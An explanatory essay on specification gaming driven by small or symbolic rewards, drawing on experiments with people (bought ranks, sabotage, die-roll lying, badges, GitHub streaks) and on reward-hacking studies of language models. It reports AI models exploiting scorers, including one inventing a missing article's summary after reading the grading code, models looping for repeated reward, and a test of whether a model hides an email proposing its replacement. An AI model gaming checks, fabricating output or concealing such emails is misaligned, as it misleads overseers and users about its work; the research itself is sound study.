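# How small and symbolic rewards drive specification gaming in people and in learned agents

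## What specification gaming is and what the size of a reward can mean

The Decoder reported that in 2026 some Meta employees left AI agents running for hours to pad their figures on an internal leaderboard whose prizes were titles such as "Token Legend". An agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game steered in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

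Both are cases of specification gaming, or gaming for short, which means meeting the letter of a rule, measure or reward while defeating its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for people and machines alike. One of its examples is a student who copies a classmate's homework. In another, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block upside down instead.

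In each case somebody wanted one thing but rewarded another, called a proxy, that was easier to check. Homework marks are a proxy for learning, and the height of a block face is a proxy for stacking. Gaming overlaps with dishonesty, since a person who misreports a result to collect a prize also satisfies a rule that rewards reported results. It also overlaps with ingenuity. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block on the same spectrum as a celebrated, unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, and concede that they have no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones, so the distinction depends on somebody knowing what the rule was for.

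Reward hacking is specification gaming by a learned agent, a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written instructions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some researchers use the term only for exploits that arise during training, while others also apply it to exploits by a finished model in use. The wider sense is better for comparing agents with people. Under the paper's test, an action is gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on some evaluation. The test does not require the model to gain anything from the score.

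A symbolic reward is a point, badge, title or rank with no money or privilege formally attached. It can still have informal consequences, for example if a manager reads the leaderboard.

### When a proxy can go wrong

Two older laws describe the general problem. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart coined in 1975, is that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Steele, 1999, *What is Goodhart's Law?*). Campbell's law, after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. His example was Chicago, where people distrusted the vote counts, on which jobs, money and power depended, but trusted the census, which politicians had seldom used.

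Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Call an agent's rule for choosing actions its policy, π, and write J(π) for the total reward that the policy earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score but worsens the result. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. It then ranks cleaning only the attic, which is worth 1 to the owner, above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth 2.

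This definition depends only on order. Multiplying the whole proxy by a thousand or a thousandth doesn't change how it ranks outcomes, so a tiny reward can be just as hackable as an enormous one. But it does matter how the proxy weights its parts relative to their true values. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen alone, even though their true value is only 2.5.

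Skalse and colleagues also proved that if an agent can use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, the only unhackable pairs of rewards are those in which one is constant. Almost every proxy fails that standard, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it too restrictive. It argues that a definition should cover reasonable proxies and set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The disagreement is partly about what one wants to know. The earlier definition identifies proxies that somebody could game, but whether anybody does, and how hard, depends on the agent and the incentive.

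### How scores train a language model

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts according to its policy, a reward function turns the outcome into a number, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high numbers more likely. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model fits this scheme. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the rollout is the finished response. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, when the whole response receives a single number. That number comes from a proxy, which may be a reward model (a separate program trained on people's judgements about which of two responses is better), a fixed check such as whether code passes a set of tests, or another language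 model acting as judge.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming problem. One passes the tests and scores 1, and the others score 0, so the average is 0.25. An attempt's advantage is its score minus a baseline, here the average. The successful attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempt more probable and those of the failures less probable, in proportion to the size of each attempt's advantage. If the successful attempt passed by exploiting a mistake in the tests, the calculation is the same, and training makes the exploit more probable.

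During training, a reward is a number in a formula that changes the model, and the model does not receive anything. After training, a model may still read about a reward in its prompt, the text that sets its task. A reward or penalty that is only announced in the prompt is a stated incentive. A binding incentive is one built into the payoffs of the task.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested announced incentives on models that had finished training. In one task, a model had to answer a series of questions stored in separate files, one of which was empty. According to the prompt, a scoring program would loosely check that every question had an answer in the right format. The score had no further consequence for the model. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program and then invented a summary of the missing article.

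### What "size" can mean

The nominal amount of a reward is its stated figure, such as a sum of money, a count of points, or a number in the scoring program. Many studies of incentives vary this amount because it is easy to change. A title has a nominal amount of zero. Nominal amounts can't be compared across different kinds of reward, since ten points are neither more nor less than ten dollars until somebody sets an exchange rate.

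A reward's nominal size is separate from its worth to the recipient. The same title may mean a good deal to an employee who expects colleagues to see it, and nothing to one who never opens the page where it appears. A person's stake is everything they stand to gain or lose by the outcome, which can include reputation or a job, so a small reward can come with a large stake. Anyone who wants to show that people game "for nothing" therefore has to show that the stake was small as well as the nominal reward.

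For an agent in training, it is usually most useful to measure a reward's size relative to the other terms in the training objective. Designers often add extra terms to the main reward, such as the length, format and style terms that Yang and colleagues list. Many also include a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the policy moves away from a reference policy. If an objective gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the requested format, doubling both values leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Raising only the format bonus to 2 makes a wrong answer in the requested format score higher than a correct answer in the wrong format.

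### How to measure gaming

"How hard" people or agents game a proxy is just as ambiguous. The simplest measure is how many of them do it. By that measure, the AI models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, mostly from the 2025 generation, look alike, because every frontier model gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

The models differ in how often they game specifications. This is usually measured by the hack rate, the share of runs in which an agent uses a known exploit. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest rate, and the two Claude models had the lowest. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the rate rose by between 32 and 170 percent.

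Such rates have to be compared with a baseline. In one of the settings, a model sorted a user's emails, one of which recommended replacing the model itself as the user's email assistant. The model might hide that email out of self-interest or because it looked unimportant. The experimenters therefore ran a second version in which the email recommended replacing an assistant for Slack, a workplace chat service. They counted hiding as gaming only to the extent that it was more frequent in the first version than in the second.

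A third measure is how much people or agents give up or risk to game the specification. They may spend money or effort or risk being caught, and an agent in training may forgo reward from other terms in its reward function. This measure comes closest to how much the reward is worth to them, but only if they bear the losses themselves. Meta paid for the tokens its employees used, so the amount of computing they wasted overstates what they gave up for a title.

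The last thing to measure is the distance between the result and the purpose. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) measured it by placing language models in small grid worlds with two scores, an observed reward and a hidden one that measures how well the model did what the designers wanted. In a world where the short route to the goal crosses a hazard, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward and 13.39 on the hidden one, each out of roughly 40.

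Subtracting one score from the other can mislead, though. In a grid version of the boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward repeatedly. This is clearly gaming, yet its hidden score (12.66) was higher than its observed score (9.43). The failure is apparent only in comparison with Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps and reached a hidden score of 48.42. The gap between the scores can also widen because a model misunderstands the task. Çağatan and Zhao left the purpose of each world out of their standard prompts, and when they told a related model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

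The four measures can change independently. A bigger prize might draw in many people who each exaggerate a little, so that the number of gamers rises while the average exaggeration among them falls. Two studies of reward size can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct, if they use different measures.

### What a simple economic model predicts

Let an agent choose an amount of gaming g. Each unit brings a reward b, and the cost rises with the square of the amount, so that each further unit costs more than the last. The agent maximises

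bg − cg²/2.

The gain from one more unit is b and its cost is cg. The agent stops where the two are equal, at

g = b/c.

If the cost parameter c stays fixed, gaming rises in proportion to the reward, so a tenfold reward produces ten times as much gaming and a negligible reward produces almost none. Gaming falls as c rises. This parameter covers effort, the chance of punishment and, for people, the lying cost, which is the discomfort or loss of self-image or reputation that comes with misreporting.

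People who inflate their figures for a title look like a counterexample, but a small change to the model accommodates them. Let each unit of gaming also bring a status value s, which the recipient enjoys whatever the nominal reward. Then

g = (b + s)/c.

With c = 1, the amounts are as follows.

| Reward b | Gaming if s = 0 | Gaming if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |

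Raising b from 0.1 to 1 increases gaming by 0.9 in both columns. That is a tenfold rise without status, but with status gaming goes only from 10.1 to 11, a rise of about 9 percent that an experiment with a modest number of participants could easily miss. A study that finds no effect of reward size may therefore have tested people who respond to the reward exactly as the model predicts, but who already had a much larger reason to game. The effect of b is easy to see again once b is as large as s.

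The prediction changes if any gaming at all carries a fixed cost F, for instance because a single lie spoils a person's view of themselves as honest. The agent then games only if the best available gain before subtracting F, (b + s)²/(2c), exceeds F. Below that threshold a larger reward has no effect, and at the threshold gaming jumps from zero to a substantial amount. The cost may also grow with the reward. If lying for ten times the money feels ten times as bad, b and c rise in proportion and, without a status value, g stays the same.

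The model fits learned agents less closely, because training strengthens whatever scored above the baseline, without the agent weighing b against c. We can still ask whether the agent games as though g = (b + s)/c, where s is any score-seeking tendency left by earlier training. But s could be used to explain away any awkward result, so it needs independent evidence, such as how much people will pay for a rank that carries no prize. The rest of the text tests the prediction, beginning with experiments of that kind.

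## Paying for a rank that carries no prize

One way to measure the status value s is to sell people a higher rank that brings them no money back.

Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, ran such an experiment with 585 students in Rennes and Lyon. The students sat at computers in groups of three and used an on-screen grid to decode numbers into letters for up to two minutes in each of ten periods. The groups changed at random before each period. At the start of every period, each student received 10 units of experimental currency, worth one euro, regardless of what they did next. They could stop whenever they liked, and each cubicle contained two magazines to read. The experimenters chose a dull task so that few people would do it for fun.

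A student who cared only about money would do no work in this experiment and would spend none of the wage on looking productive.

### The four treatments

In the baseline treatment, students saw only their own output. In the ranking treatment, the screen showed the output of all three group members as vertical bars at the end of each period, so everyone could see who had come first and last.

The other two treatments added a second stage in which students could spend their wages to change the ranking. In the "redemption" treatment, they could buy up to 20 units of false output for themselves, at five cents each. In the sabotage treatment, they could pay five cents to remove a unit from a co-worker's score. The victims lost no money. They could see that their score had dropped, but not who had lowered it.

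Charness and colleagues ran the ranking, redemption and sabotage treatments in two variants. In one, the best performer in each group received a picture of a gold medal and the worst received a donkey hat. In both, a student's new co-workers could see at the start of the next period how often the student had finished first and last, so the rank was visible to a few other people, but only during the session.

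### What the ranking did to effort

The ranking first made people work harder, which shows that symbolic rewards can increase effort as well as gaming. Without symbols, average output rose by about a quarter, from 23.15 units per period in the baseline to 28.84 in the ranking treatment. Students did nothing in 7.77 percent of baseline periods, compared with 0.60 percent of ranked ones.

Ranking was less effective when it came with medals and donkey hats. In the statistical analysis, it raised output by 5.9 units without these symbols and by only 2.7 with them. Charness and colleagues had predicted a similar effect, because earlier studies had found that small tokens can displace people's own reasons for working. People may also not want to be seen working hard for a picture of a medal.

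### How many people paid

The option to pay attracted between a third and a half of the students at least once.

| Treatment | Paid at least once | Paid in an average period | Average points bought per person per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| False output, no symbols | 35.00% | 15.34% | 0.85 |
| False output, symbols | 41.33% | 15.20% | 0.78 |
| Sabotage, no symbols | 34.72% | 6.94% | 0.41 |
| Sabotage, symbols | 51.39% | 13.75% | 1.07 |

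The percentages represent 25 saboteurs among 72 students without symbols and 37 among 72 with them, so the groups are not large. The difference in the amount of sabotage is barely statistically significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.044), and the symbols had no detectable effect on purchases of false output.

The same pictures slightly reduced honest effort and increased sabotage. Charness and colleagues suggest that the symbols motivated the most competitive students and discouraged the rest. They also suggest that students worked less because they expected sabotage, but that can't fully explain the drop, since symbols reduced effort most clearly in the ranking treatment, where nobody could sabotage anyone.

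Sabotage reduced output mostly indirectly, because students produced less to begin with. Without symbols, students in the sabotage treatment produced 25.51 units before any sabotage, 3.33 fewer than in the ranking treatment. The sabotage itself removed only about 0.4 units more. Students who never sabotaged anyone cut their effort substantially, even when nobody had sabotaged them.

### How much they paid

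In the treatments without symbols, students who bought false output bought 5.59 points on average, which cost 28 percent of the period's wage. In the treatments with symbols, they bought 5.11 points, which cost just under 26 percent. The paper labels both sets of figures "without symbols", but the second must belong to the treatments with symbols, because 15.20 percent of students buying 5.11 points each gives the average of 0.78 in the table. Saboteurs bought 4.00 points, or 20 percent of the wage, without symbols and 5.11 points with them. The figures for saboteurs probably understate their spending, because they are too low to produce the averages in the table unless they count each victim separately.

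Students who bought false output in a given period spent about a quarter of their pay on it, or about 28 cents. Only one student in seven did so in any given period, so average spending was about four cents per person per period. Many people clearly placed some value on status, but this experiment gives no reason to think that value was large. The price did not vary, so we cannot tell how many would have kept buying at fifty cents a point.

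### Were they really buying rank?

The results could reflect experimenter demand, since people in a laboratory who see a button marked "buy points" may assume that somebody wants them to press it. Charness and colleagues reply that they used neutral instructions, kept their own students out of the sample and found no sign of such a motive in a questionnaire afterwards. They add that a wish to please would not explain why behaviour differed between treatments.

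A follow-up, *Positional enhancement in effort-based social comparisons* (Nieboer, 2022), provides better evidence. Nieboer adapted the decoding task for 477 people in London, who earned a flat wage of £1 per period. He removed the medals, the records of past ranks and every mention of ranking or position, leaving only the three bars. About half of the participants still paid to raise their scores at least once, and the share ranged from 39 to 71 percent across versions of the experiment.

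This doesn't fully remove the worry, since the option to buy was still on the screen. The share of people buying fell from 32 percent in the first two periods to between 15 and 20 percent in the later ones, so some early purchases may have been curiosity, or a mistake that people learned to avoid. But in the versions where participants could not see their peers' output before buying, about a quarter of them bought points in more than half of the periods and spent roughly 35 percent of the wage each time, which is hard to explain as curiosity.

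Boredom also doesn't easily explain the purchases. The French students bought more false output when they were behind or tied with a co-worker, and saboteurs mostly targeted the person ranked immediately above them, whereas bored people might click at random. Simple nastiness doesn't easily explain this pattern either, because nasty people would have sabotaged the lowest-ranked as readily as the highest. Among Nieboer's participants who could see the ranking before buying, those in second place bought about 7 points more than those in first, and those in last place bought about 12 more, after adjusting for their own output.

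Revenge explains some of the sabotage. Students who had lost points to a saboteur in one period sabotaged more in the next, even though the groups had changed and the saboteur was usually in a different one. But revenge cannot explain why students bought false output, which didn't lower anyone's score.

*Lying in competitive environments* (Dato, Feess and Nieken, 2024) raises a more serious objection, which is that the French experiment had no treatment in which students could buy false output without learning their rank. Perhaps some people would have bought it anyway, to feel better about a poor score or to vent their irritation at the task. Nieboer's experiment has the same gap, because the only version that didn't compare purchased scores was also the only one that didn't allow purchases. Purchases depended on rank even among people with the same output, so rank was probably a large part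 of the motive, but we can't tell how large without the missing treatment.

Some people may also have bought points defensively. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2011) pointed out in *Competitive Preferences and Status as an Incentive*, an earlier draft with 345 participants, that someone who expects others to buy has a reason to buy too, to keep their place. They must still care about their place, but the amount they spend depends on their beliefs about other people as well as on how much they value rank. Nieboer found that spending rose from around 5 percent of the wage to around 10 percent when participants did not know their peers' output, presumably because they could not tell how many points they needed.

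### Is a permitted purchase gaming?

The students who bought false output didn't break any rules or lie. The experimenters sold the points, and in the redemption treatment everyone in the group could see whose score had gone up in the second stage. One could argue that the ranking measured decoding plus spending, and that people who did well at either had earned their medal.

The bars were meant to show how much each person had decoded, but a student could move up without decoding a single letter. That is gaming, even though the experimenters allowed it. Sabotage is a clearer case because it lowers total output to improve a measure of individual output.

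Because the buying of points was permitted and took place on an open market, it involved little or no lying cost and no risk of punishment. The experiments therefore show that people will pay for an empty rank, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people would cheat for one. In the b/c model, they are evidence about s when c is unusually low.

People in Nieboer's experiment seem to have wanted to rank higher on the screen, even when their peers would learn that they had bought points. Spending did not differ significantly between a version in which the screen later revealed everyone's true output and one in which it never did. If people had bought points to pass as more skilful than they were, they should have bought more when nobody could find out. Showing participants' first names made no detectable difference either. But somebody else saw the final ranking in all these versions,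 so the experiment doesn't show that people would pay for a rank that only they could see.

### Competition when the money is the same

A taste for rank should also make people more willing to lie in contests. Many experiments find more cheating in contests, but contests usually also change how much money cheating can earn. If one extra point can win a €50 prize, inventing that point may earn far more than it would under a fixed payment per point.

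Dato and colleagues ran an online experiment that held the monetary incentive constant across treatments. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result as "low" (one to four) or "high" (five or six). In the contest treatment, two participants competed for a bonus of £1.20, and the loser received £0.20. A high report beat a low one, and a random draw settled ties. Reporting "high" therefore raised the chance of the larger bonus by 50 percentage points, whatever the opponent reported.

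In a second treatment, participants worked alone and a random draw with matching probabilities replaced the opponent, so the risk and the expected gain from lying were the same as in the contest. A third treatment added a passive bystander, who received the small bonus whenever the participant received the large one. The bystander was needed because lying in a contest hurts the opponent, and people's reluctance to do that could otherwise hide their desire to beat a rival.

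Their model makes the trade-off explicit. Let D be the extra satisfaction from the larger bonus, w the satisfaction from winning as such, and φ the weight, between 0 and 1, that a person puts on the other participant's satisfaction. Someone who has rolled low will lie if the lying cost is below

- D/2 when alone,
- (1 − φ)D/2 with a bystander,
- (1 − φ)(D + w)/2 in a contest.

The halves come from the 50-percentage-point increase in the chance of the larger bonus. If D = 1, φ = 0.2 and w = 0.25, the thresholds are 0.5 alone, 0.4 with a bystander and 0.5 in the contest. Here the desire to win and the concern for the rival cancel exactly, so someone who compared only the alone and contest treatments would conclude that neither existed.

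If everyone had reported honestly, about 33 percent of reports would have been high. The actual shares were 53.9 percent alone, 49.6 percent with a bystander and 57.4 percent in the contest. If nobody who rolled high reported low, then about 31, 24 and 36 percent of those who rolled low lied, respectively.

The difference between the contest and the bystander treatment is the one that isolates the desire to win, and it is statistically significant. Dato and colleagues tested whether it arose because people had to guess what an opponent would do. They replaced the random draw with a real participant's report from an earlier contest. The share of high reports (52.6 percent) did not differ significantly from the share in the original bystander treatment and was still lower than in a newly run contest. A separate group of participants rated lying as about equally inappropriate in all three situations,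 so a looser moral standard for contests is unlikely to explain the difference.

Dishonesty did not differ significantly between the contest and working alone, so this evidence does not support the claim that competition itself makes people more dishonest. The desire to win raised dishonesty by about eight percentage points here, but other features of competition reduced it. Dato and colleagues expect the desire to be stronger where winning reflects skill, which is plausible because winning a die roll brings little prestige. Their participants were also playing for a pound, so the experiment measures what the desire to win adds to the effect of a small cash prize, not its effect alone.

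### Goals without rivals

People also inflate their results when there is nobody to beat. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students seven rounds of a word task. In each round, the students had one minute to make as many words as they could from a set of seven letters. One group was told to do its best and received $10 in advance. A second group received the same $10 and a goal of nine words per round, which only about a tenth of participants in a pilot study would have reached. The third group had the same goal and an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills, and was to keep $2 for each round in which it met the goal.

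The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made nine valid words. While the experimenters were out of the room, they put their word lists and their answers, without names, into separate sealed boxes. Each student's letters in the final round were unique, so the researchers could later match the lists to the answers without identifying anyone.

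For each student, Schweitzer and colleagues calculated the share of missed rounds that they claimed as successes. The average was 0.03 for students told to do their best, 0.08 for those with an unpaid goal and 0.13 for those with a paid one. Both goal groups overstated significantly more than the first group. Taking the averages at face value, the unpaid goal raised overstatement by five percentage points, and the offer of $2 a round added another five.

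Some false claims were probably counting errors, but students with goals should not have made more of these errors than other students, because the first nine lines in their workbooks were numbered and boxed, which if anything made counting easier.

The students saw no ranking and had no opponents, so a desire for rank does not explain their overstatements. Schweitzer and colleagues argue that reaching a goal is satisfying, that people can get some of that satisfaction just by claiming success, and that admitting failure is unpleasant. They found that students were especially likely to overstate their results when they had just missed the goal. A small lie is easier to justify than a large one, and narrowly missing a goal may be harder to accept than missing it by a lot. The French students similarly tended to buy points when they were tied, although their nearby target was another person.

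The goals had little effect on honest output. Students with the paid goal made 6.17 valid words per round, those with the unpaid goal 5.83 and those told to do their best 5.46, and these differences were not statistically significant. The one-minute rounds may have left little room for extra effort, so these results don't establish that goals generally produce more lies than work. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a review of nearly 400 studies, most of them about the benefits of specific and challenging goals.

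Researchers have disagreed about how much weight to give the harms. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who wrote that review, objected to a broader critique of goal setting in 2009. The critics' reply, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, compared goals to a potent medication with real benefits and systematic side effects. The word experiment is consistent with this position. It shows that an unpaid goal can lead people to make false claims, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary workplaces.

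### When the score becomes the aim

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers a different explanation, which he calls value capture. A person starts with rich and rather vague values, such as being healthy or doing good research. They then enter a setting that supplies a simple version of those values, usually a number, which gradually replaces the original values in their decisions. Someone buys a fitness tracker to be healthier and ends up planning the day around a step count. A researcher who wanted to understand something starts choosing projects by the citations they will bring.

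Value capture differs from a taste for rank in what the person wants. The student who buys a gold medal knows that it stands for decoding, but wants to beat two other people anyway. Someone whose values have been captured may have no rivals, and may sincerely believe that a higher number means a better life. Value capture also involves more than the satisfaction of reaching a goal, because a student can enjoy ticking a box for making nine words without coming to believe that making nine words is important.

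Reducing a goal to a number is also different from gaming the number. A person whose idea of health has shrunk to 10,000 steps may honestly walk every one of them. But once they care only about the number, they have lost the main reason not to cheat, which is that shaking the tracker raises the count without making them fitter.

The laboratory experiments offer little support for this account, but they are also a poor test of it. Purchases fell during the session in both the French experiment and Nieboer's, whereas they should probably have risen if participants had been coming to value the scores more. But those sessions lasted only about 90 and 40 minutes, and few participants would have cared much about decoding numbers into letters beforehand, so the score had no richer aim to displace. A test of value capture would need people who already cared about an activity before it was scored,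 and enough time for their reasons to change.

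## Badges, streaks and attendance awards

Students in the French experiment could buy one point or twenty, and each point moved their bar a little. Many rewards outside the laboratory are all or nothing. A website may give a badge only after 600 votes, and an employer may reward only months without a late arrival. People also don't have to compete for these rewards. Everyone who casts 600 votes can have the badge, whereas the French students sabotaged each other for a single medal.

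### Why the last step matters most

Suppose that somebody is d units short of a line, and that reaching it brings a reward worth B. If the cost of extra units again rises with the square of their number, closing the gap costs cd²/2. It is worth doing if B is greater than that, which means that

d < √(2B/c).

With c = 1, a reward worth 2 attracts people up to 2 units short of the line, a reward worth 8 attracts people up to 4 units short, and a reward worth 200 attracts people up to 20 units short. In the earlier model, which had no line, ten times the reward produced ten times as much gaming per person. With a line, ten times the reward attracts people from about three times as far away, but anyone one unit short still does exactly one unit of gaming. The total gaming that a larger reward adds therefore depends on how many people are within the added distance.

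Even a tiny reward can motivate someone who is just short of the threshold for earning it, because one easy act earns the whole reward. Further acts after that earn nothing.

If the rule requires an unbroken streak, people also have more to lose as the streak grows, even though the reward for each day stays the same. Suppose each day on a public streak counter is worth 0.1 to a programmer, who would log in on a free Saturday to make a token change only for a benefit greater than 5. The programmer rests on day 10, when a missed Saturday would end a streak worth 1, but makes the token change on day 60, when that single contribution protects a streak worth 6.

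People game a badge when they reach its threshold in ways that defeat its purpose, for example by voting on questions they haven't read. Working towards the threshold isn't gaming, since a site that offers a badge for votes presumably wants people to vote.

### Badges on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, displays users' badges next to their names. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) models how a badge changes what people do, an effect called steering.

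In their model, a user has a preferred way, p, of dividing their time between the various activities on the site and everything else in life. At each step, the user chooses an actual division, x. If a is the user's record of actions so far and a′ is the record after the next action, the value of the user's position is

U(a) = V·I(a) + θ·E[U(a′)] − g(x, p).

V is the badge's value at each step once the user has it, and I(a) is 1 if the user has the badge and 0 if not. θ is the probability that the user is still on the site at the next step, E is the expected value, and g is the penalty for departing from the user's preferred habits.

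The model predicts that users depart further from their habits as they approach the badge threshold, then return to them after crossing it. For a user one action short, an extra action earns the badge immediately. For a user twenty actions short, an extra action only brings them closer to a badge they may never earn, because they may leave the site first. Users who already have the badge receive V whatever they do, so they have no reason to keep departing from their habits.

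In this model, a more valuable badge produces more activity, but with diminishing returns. The threshold for earning the badge also matters. In one simulation, a user who would otherwise have taken about five actions of the rewarded type took the most when the badge required 75. A badge with too low a threshold stops affecting behavior early. Two badges of equal value, with their thresholds spaced apart, produced more activity than a single badge worth their combined value.

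An easy badge may achieve little. Stack Overflow awards editing badges for 1, 80 and 500 edits. According to *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020), winners of the easiest one made up more than 90 percent of the users but did little of the editing.

Anderson and colleagues then compared the model with Stack Overflow's records from July 2008 to December 2010. They studied two badges for voting on the quality of other people's posts. Civic Duty requires 300 votes on questions or answers, and Electorate requires 600 votes on questions. Electorate also has a condition about the mix of votes, but almost everyone who reaches 600 meets it. Users can see how many votes they still need.

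The researchers set day 0 as the day each user won the badge, and included only users active for at least 60 days before and after it. Voting rose substantially before day 0, then fell almost immediately to about its earlier level. Users close to the Electorate badge also cast fewer votes on answers, which don't count towards the 600 votes it requires.

These results mostly concern the amount of voting. The only sign of gaming is mentioned in the conclusion: users' votes on questions were significantly more positive before they won the Electorate badge than afterwards. Some users may have been upvoting questions to raise their vote count. But Anderson and colleagues don't say how large the difference was, and users may become more critical with experience.

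### How much of the rise was real

A user with no interest in badges might cast ten votes on a random half of all days and none on the others, for an average of five a day. The 600th vote, which earns the badge, can only come on a day when the user votes, so the user always casts ten votes on that day (day 0). If we line up thousands of such users by the day they won the badge, a graph of their average votes will spike on day 0 even though nobody changed their behaviour.

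Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, proved a general version of this result. If a user's daily count A is random, independent from day to day and unaffected by the badge, then for a high threshold the expected count on the day of the badge approaches

E[A] + Var[A]/E[A],

where Var[A] is the variance of the daily count. In the example, the mean is 5 and the variance is 25, which gives 5 + 25/5 = 10. The more irregular a person's activity, the larger the false spike.

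The formula applies only to the badge day, so it does not explain why users who showed no other response to the badge also voted more on the day before. Busy spells that last longer than a day might explain that. Neither effect can produce a rise that builds over several weeks, so the artefact exaggerates steering but does not explain all of it.

To separate the two, Hoernle and colleagues examined 6,916 users who won the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019, using data from the five weeks before and after each user earned it. They studied voting because Stack Overflow gives no reputation points for it, which ruled out points as a motive. Their model gave each user a habitual rate of voting and a shared response to the badge whose strength varied from person to person. On users it had not been fitted to, this model had a mean squared error of 0.126, compared with 0.174 for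 a model in which everyone responded equally and 0.179 for one with no response.

About 21 percent of the winners responded strongly. At the peak, they cast roughly 15 more question votes a day than usual, and after winning they almost stopped voting. Another 42 percent showed no response, and the other 37 percent were in between. The strong responders' voting fell more steeply than Anderson and colleagues' model predicts, because that model has people return to their old habits. They may have grown tired of voting, or they may never have voted much except to earn the badge.

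These shares depend on where Hoernle and colleagues drew the boundaries between the groups, and they concede that their model describes the middle group poorly. The sample also includes only users who won the Electorate badge, who are 0.18 percent of all users who vote but cast 38.4 percent of the votes. It leaves out people who chased the badge but gave up at, say, 400 votes. We therefore can't conclude that a fifth of Stack Overflow's users respond to badges.

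Hoernle and colleagues also surveyed 70 users. Badges were chosen as a reason for taking part in the site by 24 percent, and reputation score by 50 percent. Only 13 percent of those who voted gave badges as a reason for voting. The respondents had clicked on an advertisement offering $10, and some may not have wanted to admit that they work for badges, but the answers fit the voting records fairly well. As with the French students who bought false output, a modest average effect seems to come from a minority who care a lot.

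### GitHub's streak counters

User profiles on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together, used to display the user's current and longest streaks of consecutive days with a contribution. A contribution could be a commit (a saved change to the code), a proposal to merge changes into a project, or a report of a bug or other issue. In May 2016, GitHub removed both streak counters without warning.

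Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, used the removal of the streak counter as a natural experiment, a change that researchers did not arrange but can study much as if they had. If people had kept up their streaks for the sake of the counter, they should have behaved differently once it was gone.

The researchers started with 32.5 million accounts and kept 433,138 developers, each of whom had made at least 100 commits and given a location. The location was necessary because the same commit can fall on Monday in San Francisco and on Tuesday in London.

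| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks of at least 14 days that exceeded 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Average length of streaks of more than 14 days | nearly 26 days | 22 days |
| Weekend share of contributions, all developers | 21.88% | 21.79% |
| Weekend share, developers with a streak of at least 20 days | 24.33% | 23.99% |
| Days with only one contribution, within streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |

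The first two rows compare streaks that began on Mondays in the first ten weeks of 2016 and of 2017, so the time of year is the same. The other rows compare the year before the removal with the year after.

Long streaks clearly became rarer after GitHub stopped showing streak counts. Short ones hardly changed, and the average streak lasted about 2.3 days in the weeks both before and after the removal. We would expect this if developers have more at stake the longer their streak is. However, the share of developers on streaks of more than 200 days did not drop right after the removal. This fits less well, because they had the most impressive numbers to show and so should have lost the most. Perhaps daily coding had become a habit, or they kept count themselves.

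The change in weekend work is much less impressive, amounting over a full year to less than a tenth of a percentage point for all developers and about a third of a point for those with long streaks. Moldon and colleagues also estimated the immediate drop at 9.9 percentage points using one week on each side of the removal, 3.7 points using two weeks and 2.4 points using three. This rapid decline in the estimates suggests that much of the initial drop was temporary or specific to those weeks. When the researchers repeated the two-week analysis with false removal dates, no earlier week in 2016 showed as large a drop, but some weeks in September and October came close.

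Days with a single contribution most resemble gaming, because one contribution is the minimum needed to keep a streak alive. They were especially common towards the end of long streaks, where they made up over 40 percent of days before the streak counter was removed and about 36 percent afterwards. The drop suggests that some people had been making token contributions to keep the counter going. But nearly nine-tenths of the original share remained without the counter, so most of these days probably had other causes. The comparison is also partly between different people, because fewer developers kept up 60-day streaks after the removal, and those who did may have been keener programmers.

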